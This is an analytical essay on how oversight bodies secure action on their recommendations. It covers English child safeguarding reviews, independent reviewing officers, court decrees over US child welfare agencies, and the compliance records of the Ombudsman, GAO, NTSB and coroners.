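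A different explanation is that the reviews, like other inquiries into disasters, leave out almost all the cases in which the agencies shared information and the child was safe. Reviewers could therefore keep finding the same failure to share information even after it had become much rarer. England had almost ten million children under 16 at the 2001 census. About 25,700 children were on the child protection register in March 2002, meaning that several agencies had agreed a plan to protect them, while the police recorded 63 homicide victims under 16 in 2001–02.

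Some findings may also recur because several agencies will always hold different pieces of information about a family, and some parents will always deceive them. One manager told Rose and Barnes that reviews rarely found anything new, since the failures concerned the basics of good practice. Sidebotham and colleagues add that many deaths from maltreatment seem difficult or impossible to predict. Only eight of the 45 children in the 2001–03 reviews were on the register when they came to harm.

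Repetition alone is therefore poor evidence that nobody learned anything, and it doesn't show that the agencies improved either. Sidebotham and colleagues cite some evidence that deaths from maltreatment in England had fallen, but causes other than the reviews could explain the fall. Finding out whether agencies improved would also take data from areas without tragedies, and Rose and Barnes wondered how committees with no serious case reviews would know whether their practice was improving.

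The legal scholar Judith Masson thought reviews of single cases received too much money and attention for what they could reveal. In her view, the cost of the Climbié inquiry would have paid for a substantial programme of research and pilot projects. John Mattingly, who ran New York City's children's services, similarly complained in 2006 about reforms based on "tragic anecdote". But families and the public have a claim to know why a child died, whether or not the answer improves the service, and a research programme would not satisfy that claim.

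A few areas used the reviews without writing another long list of recommendations. One committee noticed that several of its recent reviews described the same faults, including poor assessments and a readiness to take parents' statements at face value. It made all managers attend a seminar on these faults, had service managers regularly sample case files, and had managers from different departments audit each other's files. The audits come close to verification, since the person checking a file did not run the service that produced it. Rose and Barnes report that the audits took a lot of work and led to changes in practice, though the evidence for this is the area's own account.

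### Recommendations addressed to the government

Local agencies can't correct everything that a review uncovers. Research in Practice's *Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel Learning Support and Capability Project* (2025), commissioned by the national Panel, examines how people learn from reviews. The researchers interviewed local safeguarding partnerships, reviewers, practitioners and families, and held focus groups with health and police staff. The sample was small, so the findings can show how people reason about reviews but not how common each view is.

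Participants nearly always described learning as more training, new tools or changes to processes and policies. One health worker objected to the emphasis on training, arguing that staff lacked the conditions to use their knowledge more than they lacked the knowledge itself. The researchers concluded that, fourteen years after Munro's final report, the shift to a systems approach had still not happened.

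Participants separated the problems they could fix locally from "bigger ticket issues", such as unregulated children's homes and the monitoring of children educated at home. Some reviewers made recommendations to national bodies anyway. Others thought the Panel did not welcome such recommendations, or assumed the government already knew about the problems. Research in Practice found that a perceived lack of national action discouraged people from making them. The reviewer's inequality predicts this, since asking for a fix is less worthwhile when it is unlikely to happen. The written record therefore understates the national problems, because some reviewers have stopped recording them.

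The local partnerships were not told how the Panel or the government would consider their national recommendations. Two decades earlier, managers had told Rose and Barnes that they were not even sure anyone in central government read the reports. In the United States, states that take federal child-abuse grants must maintain citizen review panels, whose volunteers examine how the state's child-protection agencies work. A child fatality review team, which studies children's deaths, can serve as one of these panels. The panels are slightly better placed than the local partnerships because the state must answer their reports in writing, though it can still reject everything they recommend.

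Participants told Research in Practice that agencies often start making changes before a review's final report appears, and some reports list changes already made. Judging a review only by what happens after publication would miss these changes. But the researchers also heard that it was hard to separate the effects of a review from those of new leaders, policies and budgets, so even a complete list of changes would not show how many the review had caused.

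### The proposed Child Protection Authority

In October 2022 the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse recommended a national Child Protection Authority. The government consulted on this from December 2025 to March 2026 and published its response on 7 July 2026. The government accepts that the Authority needs more than an advisory role, and intends to dissolve the Panel once the Authority is fully running.

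The UK Government envisages an Authority that could compel organisations to hand over data and evidence. The consultation had suggested letting the Authority invite agencies to meetings, but the Government's response would let it require them to attend. The Authority could also direct "learning or improvement activity" by the police, health bodies, councils and organisations in which children are suffering or likely to suffer significant harm. It could challenge a service that an agency had bought from a contractor if the service was linked to such harm. It would advise ministers and inspectorates on what to inspect, and track whether agencies had carried out key recommendations and whether children were better off as a result.

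The power to direct is the largest change because it could turn a recommendation into a binding order. Whether it does will depend on what happens to an organisation that disobeys, and the government has not yet specified a penalty. The Authority would begin with support and collaboration and escalate only when serious problems persisted, much as in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. It would set its own thresholds for escalating. It would probably still depend on others, including ministers, for the strongest measures. Ministers can already intervene in failing councils.

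Opinions differ on how strong the Authority should be. The MJ, a local-government magazine, reported that after the consultation the Children's Commissioner for England demanded an authority "with teeth" and complained that the government was moving too slowly. In *Child Protection Authority in England* (2026), RCPCH, the paediatricians' professional body, asked for either statutory powers or relationships strong enough to compel action. *Directors warning over proposed powers for child protection authority* (Lepper, 2026) reports that the directors who run councils' children's services warned that the powers must be "proportionate". These directors would be among those receiving the orders, so they have an interest in weaker powers but also some knowledge of what an order can achieve in an overstretched department.

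NCB, a children's charity, wanted the Authority to oversee national as well as local government. The response gives the Authority a role in holding government departments to account "where necessary", but places staff shortages and wider pressures on services outside its direct remit, so it could only advise on them. Its power to direct would therefore work best on training and procedures, which agencies already produce in large amounts, and could lead to more of them. Much would depend on whether the Authority used the power to require better supervision or just more training.

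The government plans to develop the Authority's functions during 2027 and to legislate "when parliamentary time allows". Until Parliament passes a law and the new body is fully operational, the Panel will continue to review serious incidents and make recommendations.

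## When child-protection bodies have powers, do they use them?

The government wants its new Child Protection Authority to be able to direct other agencies, but several existing bodies already hold powers over child-protection services. In England, reviewing officers can start a process that ends with a council in court, and ministers can take a failing service away from a council. In the United States, federal judges can supervise a state's reforms for decades and fine the state for disobeying their orders.

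### From a quiet word to the High Court

When a child in England goes into care, the council draws up a care plan covering where the child will live, schooling, health and contact with the family. Councils have not always carried out these plans. Jelicic, La Valle and colleagues (2014), in *The role of Independent Reviewing Officers (IROs) in England*, trace the present safeguard to a 2002 judgment on two such cases. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, declined to let courts go on monitoring care plans, and *independent reviewing officers* took over the job. Since 2004 every council has had to appoint these officers, most of whom are experienced social workers. They chair a review of each child's plan at least every six months and check whether the council is doing what it promised.

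Most officers work for the council whose plans they check, though they can't manage the child's case or control the money spent on it. After a review, the officer sends the decisions to a manager, and they count as agreed if the manager doesn't respond within five working days. Formally, this gives them more force than the recommendations of a serious case review. Yet Jelicic and colleagues met social workers who thought a review's decisions were only recommendations until someone approved the money.

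An officer who finds that the council isn't following the plan first talks to the social worker or the social worker's manager. If that fails, the officer can start the council's formal dispute procedure, which should finish within 20 working days. The complaint goes up through the management, though the officer may skip levels. At any point the officer can also refer the case to Cafcass, the Children and Family Court Advisory and Support Service, which is independent of the councils. *Care Planning and the Role of the Independent Reviewing Officer*, a University of East Anglia study by Dickens, Schofield and colleagues (2015), describes how Cafcass then appoints someone to investigate and try to settle the dispute. If the dispute isn't settled, Cafcass may take the council to court, for instance under the Human Rights Act. The officer can't escalate the case beyond the referral, because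 Cafcass decides whether to sue and only a judge can issue a binding order.

Independent reviewing officers almost never refer a case to Cafcass. Hinchliffe's *CAFCASS and the work of independent reviewing officers* (2007) reported no formal referrals since November 2004. By February 2015 there had been ten, according to Dickens and colleagues. The children's rights charity Article 39 later obtained a count of 20 between 2009/10 and 2018/19, reported in CYP Now's *Cafcass has 'not acted on any IRO referrals'*. If Cafcass counted the same way both times, at least ten of those came after February 2015, so referrals seem to have become slightly more common. They were still rare, given that England had almost 70,000 children in care in 2014. Cafcass did not start legal proceedings in any of the 20 cases.

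### Do councils give way before a referral?

Perhaps officers rarely need to refer a case because councils give in first. Officers do use the earlier steps. In the survey by Dickens and colleagues, 76% had used their council's formal dispute procedure in the previous year, and the median was three times. In a larger survey of 295 officers, the National Children's Bureau's *The role of IROs in England* (2013), only 27% said they had not used the procedure in the past year. Of those who had, 65% said it always or often dealt with their concerns satisfactorily.

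The bureau also read the reports on all eight referrals that Cafcass had accepted by January 2012. Cafcass agreed with the officer in every case that the council's service was deficient, and all eight ended without a court ruling. In one, a council intended to move a child away from a foster mother who wanted to become the long-term carer. Cafcass investigated, consulted the child and recommended that the child stay, which the council seems to have accepted. Some councils were hostile and would not cooperate with the investigation, but they eventually settled. Officers whom Jelicic and colleagues interviewed said they had occasionally used just the threat of a referral to get their concerns addressed.

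Dickens and colleagues draw on later work by Keith Hawkins, who had studied pollution inspectors who also kept prosecution in reserve. Hawkins argues that law is usually a last resort and works by pushing people to negotiate. Dickens and colleagues conclude that the number of referrals does not indicate how effective the officers are. This is only a partial defence, because an officer who never objects would also refer nobody.

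It is also unclear how much a council has to fear from a referral to Cafcass. Article 39 called it "implausible" that no child in care had suffered a violation serious enough for Cafcass to sue. Cafcass replied that in most of the referred cases the council had changed its decision. Both could be true, since Cafcass saw only the cases that officers sent it. A council that knew Cafcass's record would not expect to be sued, but it might still want to avoid an outside investigation.

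Officers made 104 enquiries to the Cafcass helpline between April 2010 and October 2012. In councils that the inspectorate, Ofsted, had rated "adequate" or "inadequate", 46% had raised a query, against 23% in better-rated ones. This suggests that officers look for outside help when the internal route isn't working. One would expect the opposite pattern if bad councils simply intimidated their officers. However, calling a helpline commits an officer to much less than making a formal referral does.

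Officers settle most problems in conversations that nobody records. In one of the four councils that Jelicic and colleagues studied, officers raised problems informally in about a fifth of cases and formally in about 1%. One officer told the East Anglia researchers that after returning from a review, he had gone upstairs to speak to two team managers about children he was worried about. He was sure that these talks made a difference, and he may well have been right, but no one could verify it from the files.

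Self-reports can also overstate how often officers use their powers. In the National Children's Bureau survey, 6% of officers said they had referred a case to Cafcass in the previous year. Cafcass recorded far fewer referrals than this implies, and the bureau suspects that some officers confused an enquiry with a referral.

### Pressure, sympathy and lack of time

The other obvious explanation is that officers hold back because they depend on the council for their jobs. Some of the testimony supports this. One officer recalled managers making clear that they would view him unfavourably if he mentioned a young person's legal status again. Another, from the same council, said managers had once told officers to "back off" with their formal alerts because these were hurting social workers' morale. Both thought things had since improved.

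The surveys suggest that such pressure exists but is not the usual reason officers stay silent. Among officers who had not contacted Cafcass, 87% said concerns were best handled internally, 12% mentioned Cafcass's poor reputation and 8% feared for their jobs. People may be reluctant to admit fear, or may come to believe that what is convenient is also right. When asked whether senior managers valued their role, 41% of officers said yes and 30% said no.

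Dickens and colleagues found that 81% of council employees had used formal procedures, compared with 50% of self-employed officers. This is the opposite of what we might expect if employment by the council were the main obstacle to challenging it. But the sample included only ten self-employed officers, and they may have been worried about having their contracts renewed.

Officers also need legal advice from someone who doesn't work for the council. Government guidance entitles them to it, yet 80% of the directors of children's services who answered the bureau's survey named the council's own legal department as a source. One officer complained of having been "nobbled" by a council solicitor who saw the job as protecting the council. Without a lawyer, it is difficult to tell whether a bad plan also breaches a child's human rights. Jelicic and colleagues report an argument, made at a seminar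 on their research, that officers were unclear about the threshold for a referral.

Sympathy with colleagues can have the same effect as fear. Dickens et al. describe Marcus, a nine-year-old with serious learning difficulties. His officer recorded at the first review that the boy needed a long-term plan. At the fourth review, when Marcus had been in care for more than a year, he still didn't have one. The officer knew that the responsible team was being reorganised and had lost its manager, and saw no point in "jumping up and down". He admitted that he should have pressed harder. The researchers are more forgiving, because an officer who has to work with the same managers on dozens of other cases may gain something by being patient with this one, even though it meant another delay for Marcus.

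Many officers don't have time to find out what is happening in their cases. The guidance recommends a caseload of 50 to 70 children for a full-time officer. The bureau found averages of 63 in London, 88 in the county councils and 96 in the metropolitan districts. Only about half of officers said they could always or often monitor a case between reviews. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an officer with 96 children has formal authority over the plans but little real authority. Once the bureau allowed for training and management support, caseload did not predict how well officers thought they could challenge poor practice. But that finding is about perceptions, and overworked officers may not notice what they have missed.

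### Two brothers in Lancashire

In the best-documented failure of a reviewing officer, managers made no threats. Two brothers, known as A and S, went into the care of Lancashire County Council in 1998, when both were very young. In 2001 a court *freed* them for adoption, which ended their legal ties to their family and left the council as their only legal parent. The council found no adoptive family and stopped looking in March 2004. It should then have asked the court to revoke the freeing orders, so that the boys could see their relatives again and have someone to represent them in court.

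Every review from then on recommended that, according to the Law Gazette's *Social services*, a report of the 2012 judgment, but the council never did it. Social workers repeatedly told the reviewing officers that legal proceedings were under way when they were not. The officer who took over in 2006 believed for a time that the boys were under an ordinary care order. Each boy had 35 reviews between 1999 and 2011. In those years, at least two sets of foster carers abused them, and the younger boy, S, moved 96 times between placements of all kinds.

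In June 2012 Mr Justice Peter Jackson declared that both the council and the officer had breached the boys' human rights. The officer's failures included not making sure the council acted on the reviews and not referring the case to Cafcass. The boys had brought the court case themselves, with the help of lawyers. The officer apologised to them and gave the court a long account of his working conditions, which UK Human Rights Blog's *Care system failures breach children's human rights* (2012) summarises. He had poor training, no supervision and, in 2006, about 200 cases. The judge praised his courage in describing these conditions.

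Neither of the two simple explanations fits this case very well. Nobody threatened a referral, so the threat settled nothing. But the officer doesn't seem to have been protecting the council. He didn't know of any problem that another recommendation couldn't fix. A single check of the boys' legal status by someone who didn't rely on the social workers' word could have stopped the cycle years earlier.

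The council later faced a claim for £210,734 in legal costs, as Smith (2013) reports in *Local authority ordered to pay substantial costs in family human rights case*. The judge regretted the effect on the council's budget but called its conduct over many years "blatantly unlawful and unreasonable". He had also suggested that if officers could not get proper legal advice, this might be an argument for removing them from council control. A House of Lords committee recommended their removal in 2013. The government refused, and wrote to councils asking them to review and improve the service. Most of the officers and managers in the East Anglia study also opposed the move, partly because officers inside a council find it easier to learn what is happening and who to talk to.

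The family-law blog Suesspicious Minds reports a later case against West Sussex County Council in which a court again declared that the reviewing officer had not challenged the council robustly enough. An independent review of children's social care then proposed abolishing the role. Its chair, Josh MacAlister, wanted an independent advocate to replace the officers, according to CYP Now's *Care Review 'fails to understand' IRO role, critics claim*. Social work bodies and charities objected, and Community Care reports that the government kept the officers and promised to strengthen their role.

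### Taking the service away from the council

Ministers have stronger powers than reviewing officers and use them more often. Ofsted grades each council's children's services, and a grade of "inadequate" almost automatically triggers intervention, although ministers choose how far to go. They may begin with an improvement notice, which sets out what the council must fix. They can also issue a legally binding direction and appoint a commissioner, an outside expert who advises on whether the council can improve the service itself. If it can't, ministers can have the service moved to a *children's trust*, a separate organisation that runs it on the council's behalf. The council keeps its legal duties and keeps paying for the service.

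Doncaster council, in South Yorkshire, lost control of its children's services to a trust in 2014, about five years after the government first intervened there. Ofsted rated the services inadequate again in 2015 and "good" in early 2018, more than three years after the trust took over and about nine years after the first intervention. In 2022 the rating fell to "requires improvement", and the council took the services back that year.

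Birmingham's children's services spent roughly a decade at Ofsted's lowest grade. A trust took them over in April 2018, and Ofsted raised them to "requires improvement" after an inspection that December. They reached "good" in 2023. Eight months is little time to turn round such a large service, so some of the improvement had probably begun while the council was still in charge. The trust also inherited most of the same staff and the same families.

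The effect of any of these measures is hard to judge, because ministers step in when a service is at its worst, and some services would have recovered anyway. A fair comparison would need equally bad councils that ministers left alone, and there are hardly any. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reviewed the whole system in *Children in need of help or protection* (2016) and concluded that the education department's efforts since 2010 had not yet made services good enough. A trigger that depends on inspections is also slow, because a service can get worse for a long time before the inspectors return.

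### Court decrees that last for decades

In the United States, lawyers can sue a state's child-welfare agency in a *class action*, a single case on behalf of all the children in the same position. The state often settles. The judge may then approve the settlement as a *consent decree*, which binds the state like any other court order, and appoint an independent monitor to report on whether the state is complying. If the state doesn't comply, the judge can hold it in contempt of court and impose fines. This process provides an outside check, a binding order and a penalty, all of which a reviewing officer lacks.

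These cases are common and can last decades. A survey by the Child Welfare League of America and the American Bar Association covered 35 court actions from 1995 to 2005. Connecticut agreed to a decree in 1991 and left court supervision in 2022. A case against the District of Columbia lasted from 1989 to 2021.

Some agencies did improve under supervision. New Jersey had more than 12,000 children in foster care when it settled its case in 2003, and about 3,000 when it left supervision twenty years later. It also cut its caseworkers' caseloads. The lower caseloads are better evidence of success than the smaller foster-care population, because the decree dealt with caseloads directly and a monitor checked them. A state can reduce its foster-care population by leaving children in danger at home, and numbers have also fallen in other states without a decree.

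### Texas: one fine that worked and one that did not

Texas kept fighting a lawsuit over its foster care system. Lawyers filed the suit in 2011 on behalf of roughly 12,000 children in the state's long-term foster care. After a trial, Judge Janis Graham Jack ruled in December 2015 that Texas was violating the children's constitutional right to be free from an unreasonable risk of harm. She found that caseworkers had far too many children and that the state did too little to oversee the places where the children lived.

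Texas appealed. In 2018 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the findings on caseloads and oversight, overturned others, and cut the judge's orders back to what it thought the constitution required. The judge revised her orders and Texas appealed again. She could not start to enforce what was left, with two monitors reporting to her, until the Fifth Circuit decided the second appeal in July 2019, more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

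One order required an adult to stay awake through the night in larger foster placements, to stop children from abusing one another. In November 2019 the judge found that Texas had not complied and fined it $50,000 a day. Within days the state certified that the supervision was in place, and it paid $150,000 in all. That is a trivial sum for Texas, so embarrassment and the prospect of further fines probably did more to make the state act than the amount it paid.

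In April 2024 the judge held Texas in contempt again, this time for slow and poor investigations into reports that children with intellectual disabilities had been abused or neglected. She fined the state $100,000 a day. The Fifth Circuit suspended the fine within days and threw out the contempt ruling in October. It held that the fines amounted to a criminal punishment, which would have required the safeguards of a criminal trial, and that the judge had given Texas too little credit for the steps it had taken. It also removed her from the case for her hostility towards the state's officials. The underlying orders remained in place, and a new judge took over the case.

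The first order, to have an adult awake at night, was much easier to obey than the second, on investigations. A monitor can visit at three in the morning and check whether an adult is awake. A good investigation depends on trained staff, time and judgement, so a state can make real progress and still have many bad investigations. A daily fine is better suited to the first kind of failing, but even then a higher court can overturn it.

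### Do decrees make agencies chase targets?

In *Democracy by Decree* (2003), Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod argue that decrees take control of public services from elected politicians and give it to a small group of lawyers, monitors and officials. A governor who inherits a decree has to fund whatever it lists, even if the money would help more children elsewhere. If a decree caps caseloads but does not mention help for families whose children are still at home, the state will cut that help first when money is short, and more children may end up in care.

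A decree can also reward whatever is easy to count, much as the demand for "SMART" recommendations did in English reviews. If it requires caseworkers to visit 90% of children every month, they can meet the target with ten-minute visits in which they learn nothing.

Kathleen Noonan, Charles Sabel and William Simon replied to this kind of criticism in *Legal Accountability in the Service-Based Welfare State* (2009). They accept much of it as a description of older decrees, which tried to run an agency through detailed rules. But they point to Alabama and Utah, where court cases led agencies to work towards broad principles and revise their methods as they learned what went wrong. Reviewers took a sample of cases, interviewed the child, the family and the professionals in each, and judged how the child was doing and how well the agency had responded. The results went to both the staff and the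 court, so the reviews served as training as well as verification.

This answers the complaint about targets better than the one about budgets, since a judge who enforces broad principles can still force a state to spend. Noonan, Sabel and Simon also chose two states where they thought reform had gone well. Their cases show that a court can supervise an agency without a long list of quotas, but not how often that would work in states that, like Texas, contest the orders at every stage. Alabama agreed to its decree in 1991 and remained under court supervision until 2007.

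## How do some bodies without powers get most of their recommendations carried out?

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman investigates the public's complaints about councils and social care in England. Councils may lawfully refuse its recommendations, but they acted on them in 99.9% of cases in 2025–26, according to the ombudsman's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*. Texas, by contrast, fought a federal judge's orders for years.

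Three other bodies that can only recommend corrections have less success. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and coroners in England and Wales investigate certain deaths. All four have legal rights to obtain evidence, so they are not entirely powerless, but they can't order anyone to fix the problems they find.

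### Forty-two weeks in a bed and breakfast

Anyone complaining about a council must first use its own complaints procedure, which usually has two stages. The Ombudsman then decides whether to investigate. In 2025–26 it decided 22,006 complaints, investigated 4,335 and upheld 3,707, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation "once-in-a-generation" chance to fix public services*. Where the council was at fault, the Ombudsman may recommend an apology or a payment to the complainant. It often also recommends changing the service to prevent the same thing happening to others. The council sees a draft first and can check whether the deadlines are realistic.

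Once the council agrees, the Ombudsman demands evidence of what the council has done or will do. The council supplies this evidence itself, but child safeguarding reviews rarely get even this much verification. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Annual Review of Local Government Complaints 2024-25* (2025) gives a compliance rate of 99.7%, with only ten cases in which the Ombudsman was not satisfied. In more than 500 cases (18%), the council acted late. A year later, councils were late in more than 750 cases, although the Ombudsman had upheld only 4% more complaints. Councils seem to be getting slower while the compliance rate improves.

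Leicester City Council was one of the few to refuse a recommendation. It had left a family in unsuitable bed-and-breakfast accommodation for 42 weeks longer than it should have. In October 2025 the Ombudsman recommended an apology, £500 for distress and £3,525 for the extra weeks (about £84 a week). The council agreed to everything except the £3,525.

A council that refuses a recommendation has to consider the Ombudsman's report at a full council meeting or a similarly senior level, and reply formally. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Ombudsman can publish a further report, as it did in March 2026 with *Leicester City Council (24 005 927 fr)* (Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, 2026). Leicester then had three months to respond, and its officers and cabinet could not recommend another refusal without taking the matter to the full council. The council feared that paying would set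 an expensive precedent. The Ombudsman replied that there was no evidence for this, especially as fewer families were now living in such accommodation.

Leicester gave in the same month. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Families due to receive long-overdue remedies after Leicester City Council reverses refusal* explains that the Ombudsman had warned the council before publishing the further report. The council also agreed to pay £1,750 to a woman who had fled domestic violence with her family. In her case, it had still refused to comply after both a report and a further report. *Ombudsman writes to Secretary of State after council refuses to accept recommendation* describes how the Ombudsman also took its concerns about Leicester to a cabinet minister. It is hard to tell which of these steps changed the council's mind.

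Cost does not explain every refusal. According to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, after a report in August 2025 on its treatment of a homeless man, South Kesteven council refused to apologise, to pay him £1,175 or to remind its staff of the correct legal test, which would have cost almost nothing.

The Ombudsman seldom needs to go this far. In 2024–25 it upheld 3,552 complaints and published 26 reports, many of them for reasons other than a refusal. Councils also know that the government monitors them. Under its 2024 guidance on how councils should perform, the Ombudsman's reports count as possible signs of failure, and ministers can intervene in a failing council.

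### Two different 77 per cents

GAO made 1,833 new recommendations in the 2025 financial year. Agencies don't have to adopt them, but an agency's head must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about them. GAO lists its open recommendations on a public website, and its own staff decide when an agency has done enough.

For years GAO reported the share of its recommendations that agencies had implemented after four years. Starting with its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, it allows them five. This raises the rate without any extra work by the agencies, because recommendations implemented in the fifth year now count. Legis1 reports that the rate in January 2026 was 77%, for recommendations GAO had made five years earlier.

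GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* gives another 77% figure, for GAO's work since 2011 on duplicated programmes and possible savings. It counts 1,662 of 2,148 recommendations to Congress and agencies as addressed, including 124 that they had only partly addressed. Without those, the figure is 72%.

An agency can appear to do much worse than the government-wide rate when only its open recommendations are counted, because that leaves out everything it has already finished. Legis1 contrasts the government-wide rate with NASA, which made no progress in a year on four recommendations that GAO considers a priority. The Department of Homeland Security implemented five of 39 priority recommendations in a little over a year, according to HSToday's *GAO*. Both agencies also had far less than five years to deal with their open recommendations, so comparing them with the government-wide rate is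 unfair.

GAO's audience probably helps it more than its tracking does. Congressional committees sent GAO 538 requests for work in the 2025 financial year, so many of its reports go to people who asked for them and who control the agencies' budgets. Congress can also turn a recommendation into a binding order. A 2025 budget law that drew on GAO's work requires the Office of Personnel Management to check which relatives of federal employees are eligible for their health insurance, which could save about $2 billion over ten years. But Congress is slow to act on advice addressed to itself. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* reports 277 open recommendations. By February 2026, members had introduced bills that would at least partly address 103 of them.

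### Automatic brakes for trains

The NTSB makes many of its recommendations to the Department of Transportation, which includes the regulators for aviation and railways. The department must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The NTSB then judges whether the response is acceptable. The U.S. Code's *Title 49 Transportation* also requires the NTSB to send Congress a yearly list of the recommendations it closed after judging the department's response unacceptable, with any explanation it received.

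In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations and recorded 76 closures, 67 of them (88%) acceptable and nine unacceptable, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. The 67 aren't a share of the 131, because the NTSB counts a new recommendation once, however many organisations receive it, but counts its closure separately for each recipient. Many of the closures will also concern recommendations from earlier years. The 88% excludes recommendations that are still open, even if a regulator has gone a decade without adopting or rejecting them.

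A recipient can therefore act on very few recommendations even when the overall figure is high. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to a journalism centre's analysis that Trains.com summarised in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

The railway regulator also made one of the longest refusals. *Positive train control* is a system that brakes a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The NTSB first asked the regulator to look into automatic control after two trains collided head-on in Connecticut in 1969, and from 1990 it kept the idea on its list of most wanted improvements. The regulator declined to require the system because it thought the cost would far exceed the safety benefits. In September 2008, a commuter train whose driver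 had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress passed a law requiring the system on many lines, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

The NTSB was right about the danger, but the regulator had reason to object. Even when it wrote the rule that Congress had demanded, it estimated the costs at about twenty times the safety benefits. The NTSB doesn't have to weigh costs and benefits before making a recommendation, but a regulator usually does. A low compliance rate can therefore mean that the regulator is neglecting safety, that the advice is too expensive, or both.

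In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the NTSB made 50 recommendations, and it is now waiting for answers. Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, insisted that recipients must implement all 50 to prevent another such collision. The Air Current reports that the transport department's inspector general has agreed to audit the aviation regulator.

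### Letters that nobody follows up

A coroner who finds a risk of further deaths during an investigation has a legal duty to report it. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, the coroner sends the report to a person or organisation that may be able to reduce the risk, such as a hospital or a government department. The recipient must reply in writing within 56 days, although nobody can fine a recipient for failing to do so. The Chief Coroner publishes most of the reports and replies.

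No official body monitors the replies, so researchers do. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, founded by the epidemiologist Georgia Richards, found that 1,495 reports (28%) had received no response and 741 (14%) only a partial one, according to Patient Safety Learning. That leaves about 58% with a full response.

Response rates differ a good deal among recipients of the same kind. In *Deaths in the NHS*, Richards (2024) found published responses to two-thirds of the reports sent to the South East Coast and Yorkshire ambulance services, but to only 35% of those sent to London's. The true rates could be higher if some replies were never published.

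Nobody can challenge an empty reply, as the bereaved family in HSSIB's working group learned. The coroner can't request a progress report either, so there is no official figure for how many of the dangers have been removed. Voicing Loss points out that Australia and New Zealand have recorded all their coroners' recommendations in a national database since 2000. Researchers there use it to monitor deaths.

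### Why the ombudsman does better than the coroner

The four success rates measure different things, so they don't form a league table.

| Body | Latest result | What counts as success | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | 99.9% in 2025–26 | The council has carried out what it agreed to, even if late | The Ombudsman, using the council's evidence |
| GAO | 77% by January 2026 | An agency has implemented the recommendation within five years | GAO's staff |
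| NTSB | 67 acceptable closures and nine unacceptable in 2025 | The recipient's action satisfies the NTSB | The NTSB |
| Coroners | About 58% full responses | The recipient has replied | Researchers, unofficially |

These bodies also differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate what makes advice effective, but comparing them suggests that a duty to reply, a popular proposal, is not enough on its own. Meta, for example, has accepted such a duty towards its Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The law has for years required recipients of coroners' reports to reply by a deadline, but many don't. The Ombudsman and GAO both have staff who compare each reply with the recommendation and keep the case open if the two don't match, whereas a coroner's file effectively closes whether or not a reply arrives.

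All four bodies name a recipient, but this helps only if the recipient can make the correction. This is a problem for the Ombudsman in cases about children with special educational needs. Councils are legally responsible for these children's support, but schools provide much of it, and the Ombudsman can't investigate what happens inside a school. A council may therefore accept a recommendation in good faith and then have to persuade a head teacher to carry it out.

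Recommendations are also more likely to be carried out when they are cheap and precise. A council told to pay a family £3,525 knows exactly what to do, and anyone can check whether it has paid. Positive train control, by contrast, meant fitting new equipment to thousands of trains and long stretches of track. A cheap, precise recommendation can still fail, as one did in South Kesteven, but the Ombudsman has few such cases.

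It helps an advisory body to have a more powerful body behind it, provided the powerful body takes an interest. Bovens calls this arrangement diagonal accountability. The Ombudsman can report a refusal to elected councillors, and GAO works for the committees that fund the agencies. Congress also stands behind the NTSB, but it did not require automatic brakes until 25 people had died.

### What councils do after they say yes

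We need to know what councils are agreeing to before we can conclude from the Ombudsman's figures that an overseer doesn't need the power to give orders. Thomas (2026), in *Set up to fail?*, studied the Ombudsman's recommendations on special educational needs through 27 interviews with officials from 21 councils and two health boards. He found no council that had rejected a report, but the officials were much less sure that their services had improved.

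Some recommendations required very little. Councils have 20 weeks to assess a child and issue a plan for the child's support, and the Ombudsman often tells them to remind staff of this limit. One officer said that all the staff already knew it, and that complying just meant sending everyone an email. The Ombudsman asked another council, which was meeting the limit in about 16% of cases, up from 1% a year earlier, for a plan to improve its timing. The council could carry out that recommendation in full by handing over the improvement plan, even though most of the children were still waiting more than 20 weeks.

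The Ombudsman also adjusts its requests to what councils can manage. Some councils had objected to recommendations they considered utopian, including one that touched on the shortage of places in special schools, and an officer said the Ombudsman had accepted the objection. Another council wrote to explain what it was already doing about delays, after which the Ombudsman stopped making recommendations on the subject. Both responses were reasonable, but they mean that the count of recommendations leaves out those that councils were most likely to fail to carry out.

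Redress for one family is much easier to obtain than a better service for everyone. The Ombudsman usually recommends between £900 and £2,400 for each term of education a child has missed. A council can pay this quickly, though the money typically comes from the budget of the service that failed the child. One officer described a vicious cycle in which the council could not afford a good service and then had to pay out because the service was poor.

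The Ombudsman checks that councils have taken the agreed steps, but it doesn't have the capacity to find out whether the service is any better years later. Total complaints rose by 33% in 2025–26, and more than a third of the cases it upheld were about special educational needs. Complaints could have risen even if every recommendation had helped, because the number of children with a support plan grew from 240,000 in 2015 to 576,000 in 2024.

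The Ombudsman's advice changed some services. A complaint against Rochdale council led the Ombudsman to look at other families' cases, and it found a backlog of nearly 1,500 plan reviews. It recommended that the council write an action plan, report progress to councillors every quarter and publish the results, which let those families follow the work. Another council appointed staff specifically to review plans, and its delays fell.

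Critical reports also gave officials an argument against their colleagues. One senior officer said that political embarrassment had led the council to pay for more educational psychologists, although no one would admit it. A director had used pressure from the Ombudsman to get more money for a service that had only about a third of what it needed. These are the officials' own accounts, and Thomas did not interview families. However, the officials had no obvious reason to flatter a body that regularly finds fault with them.

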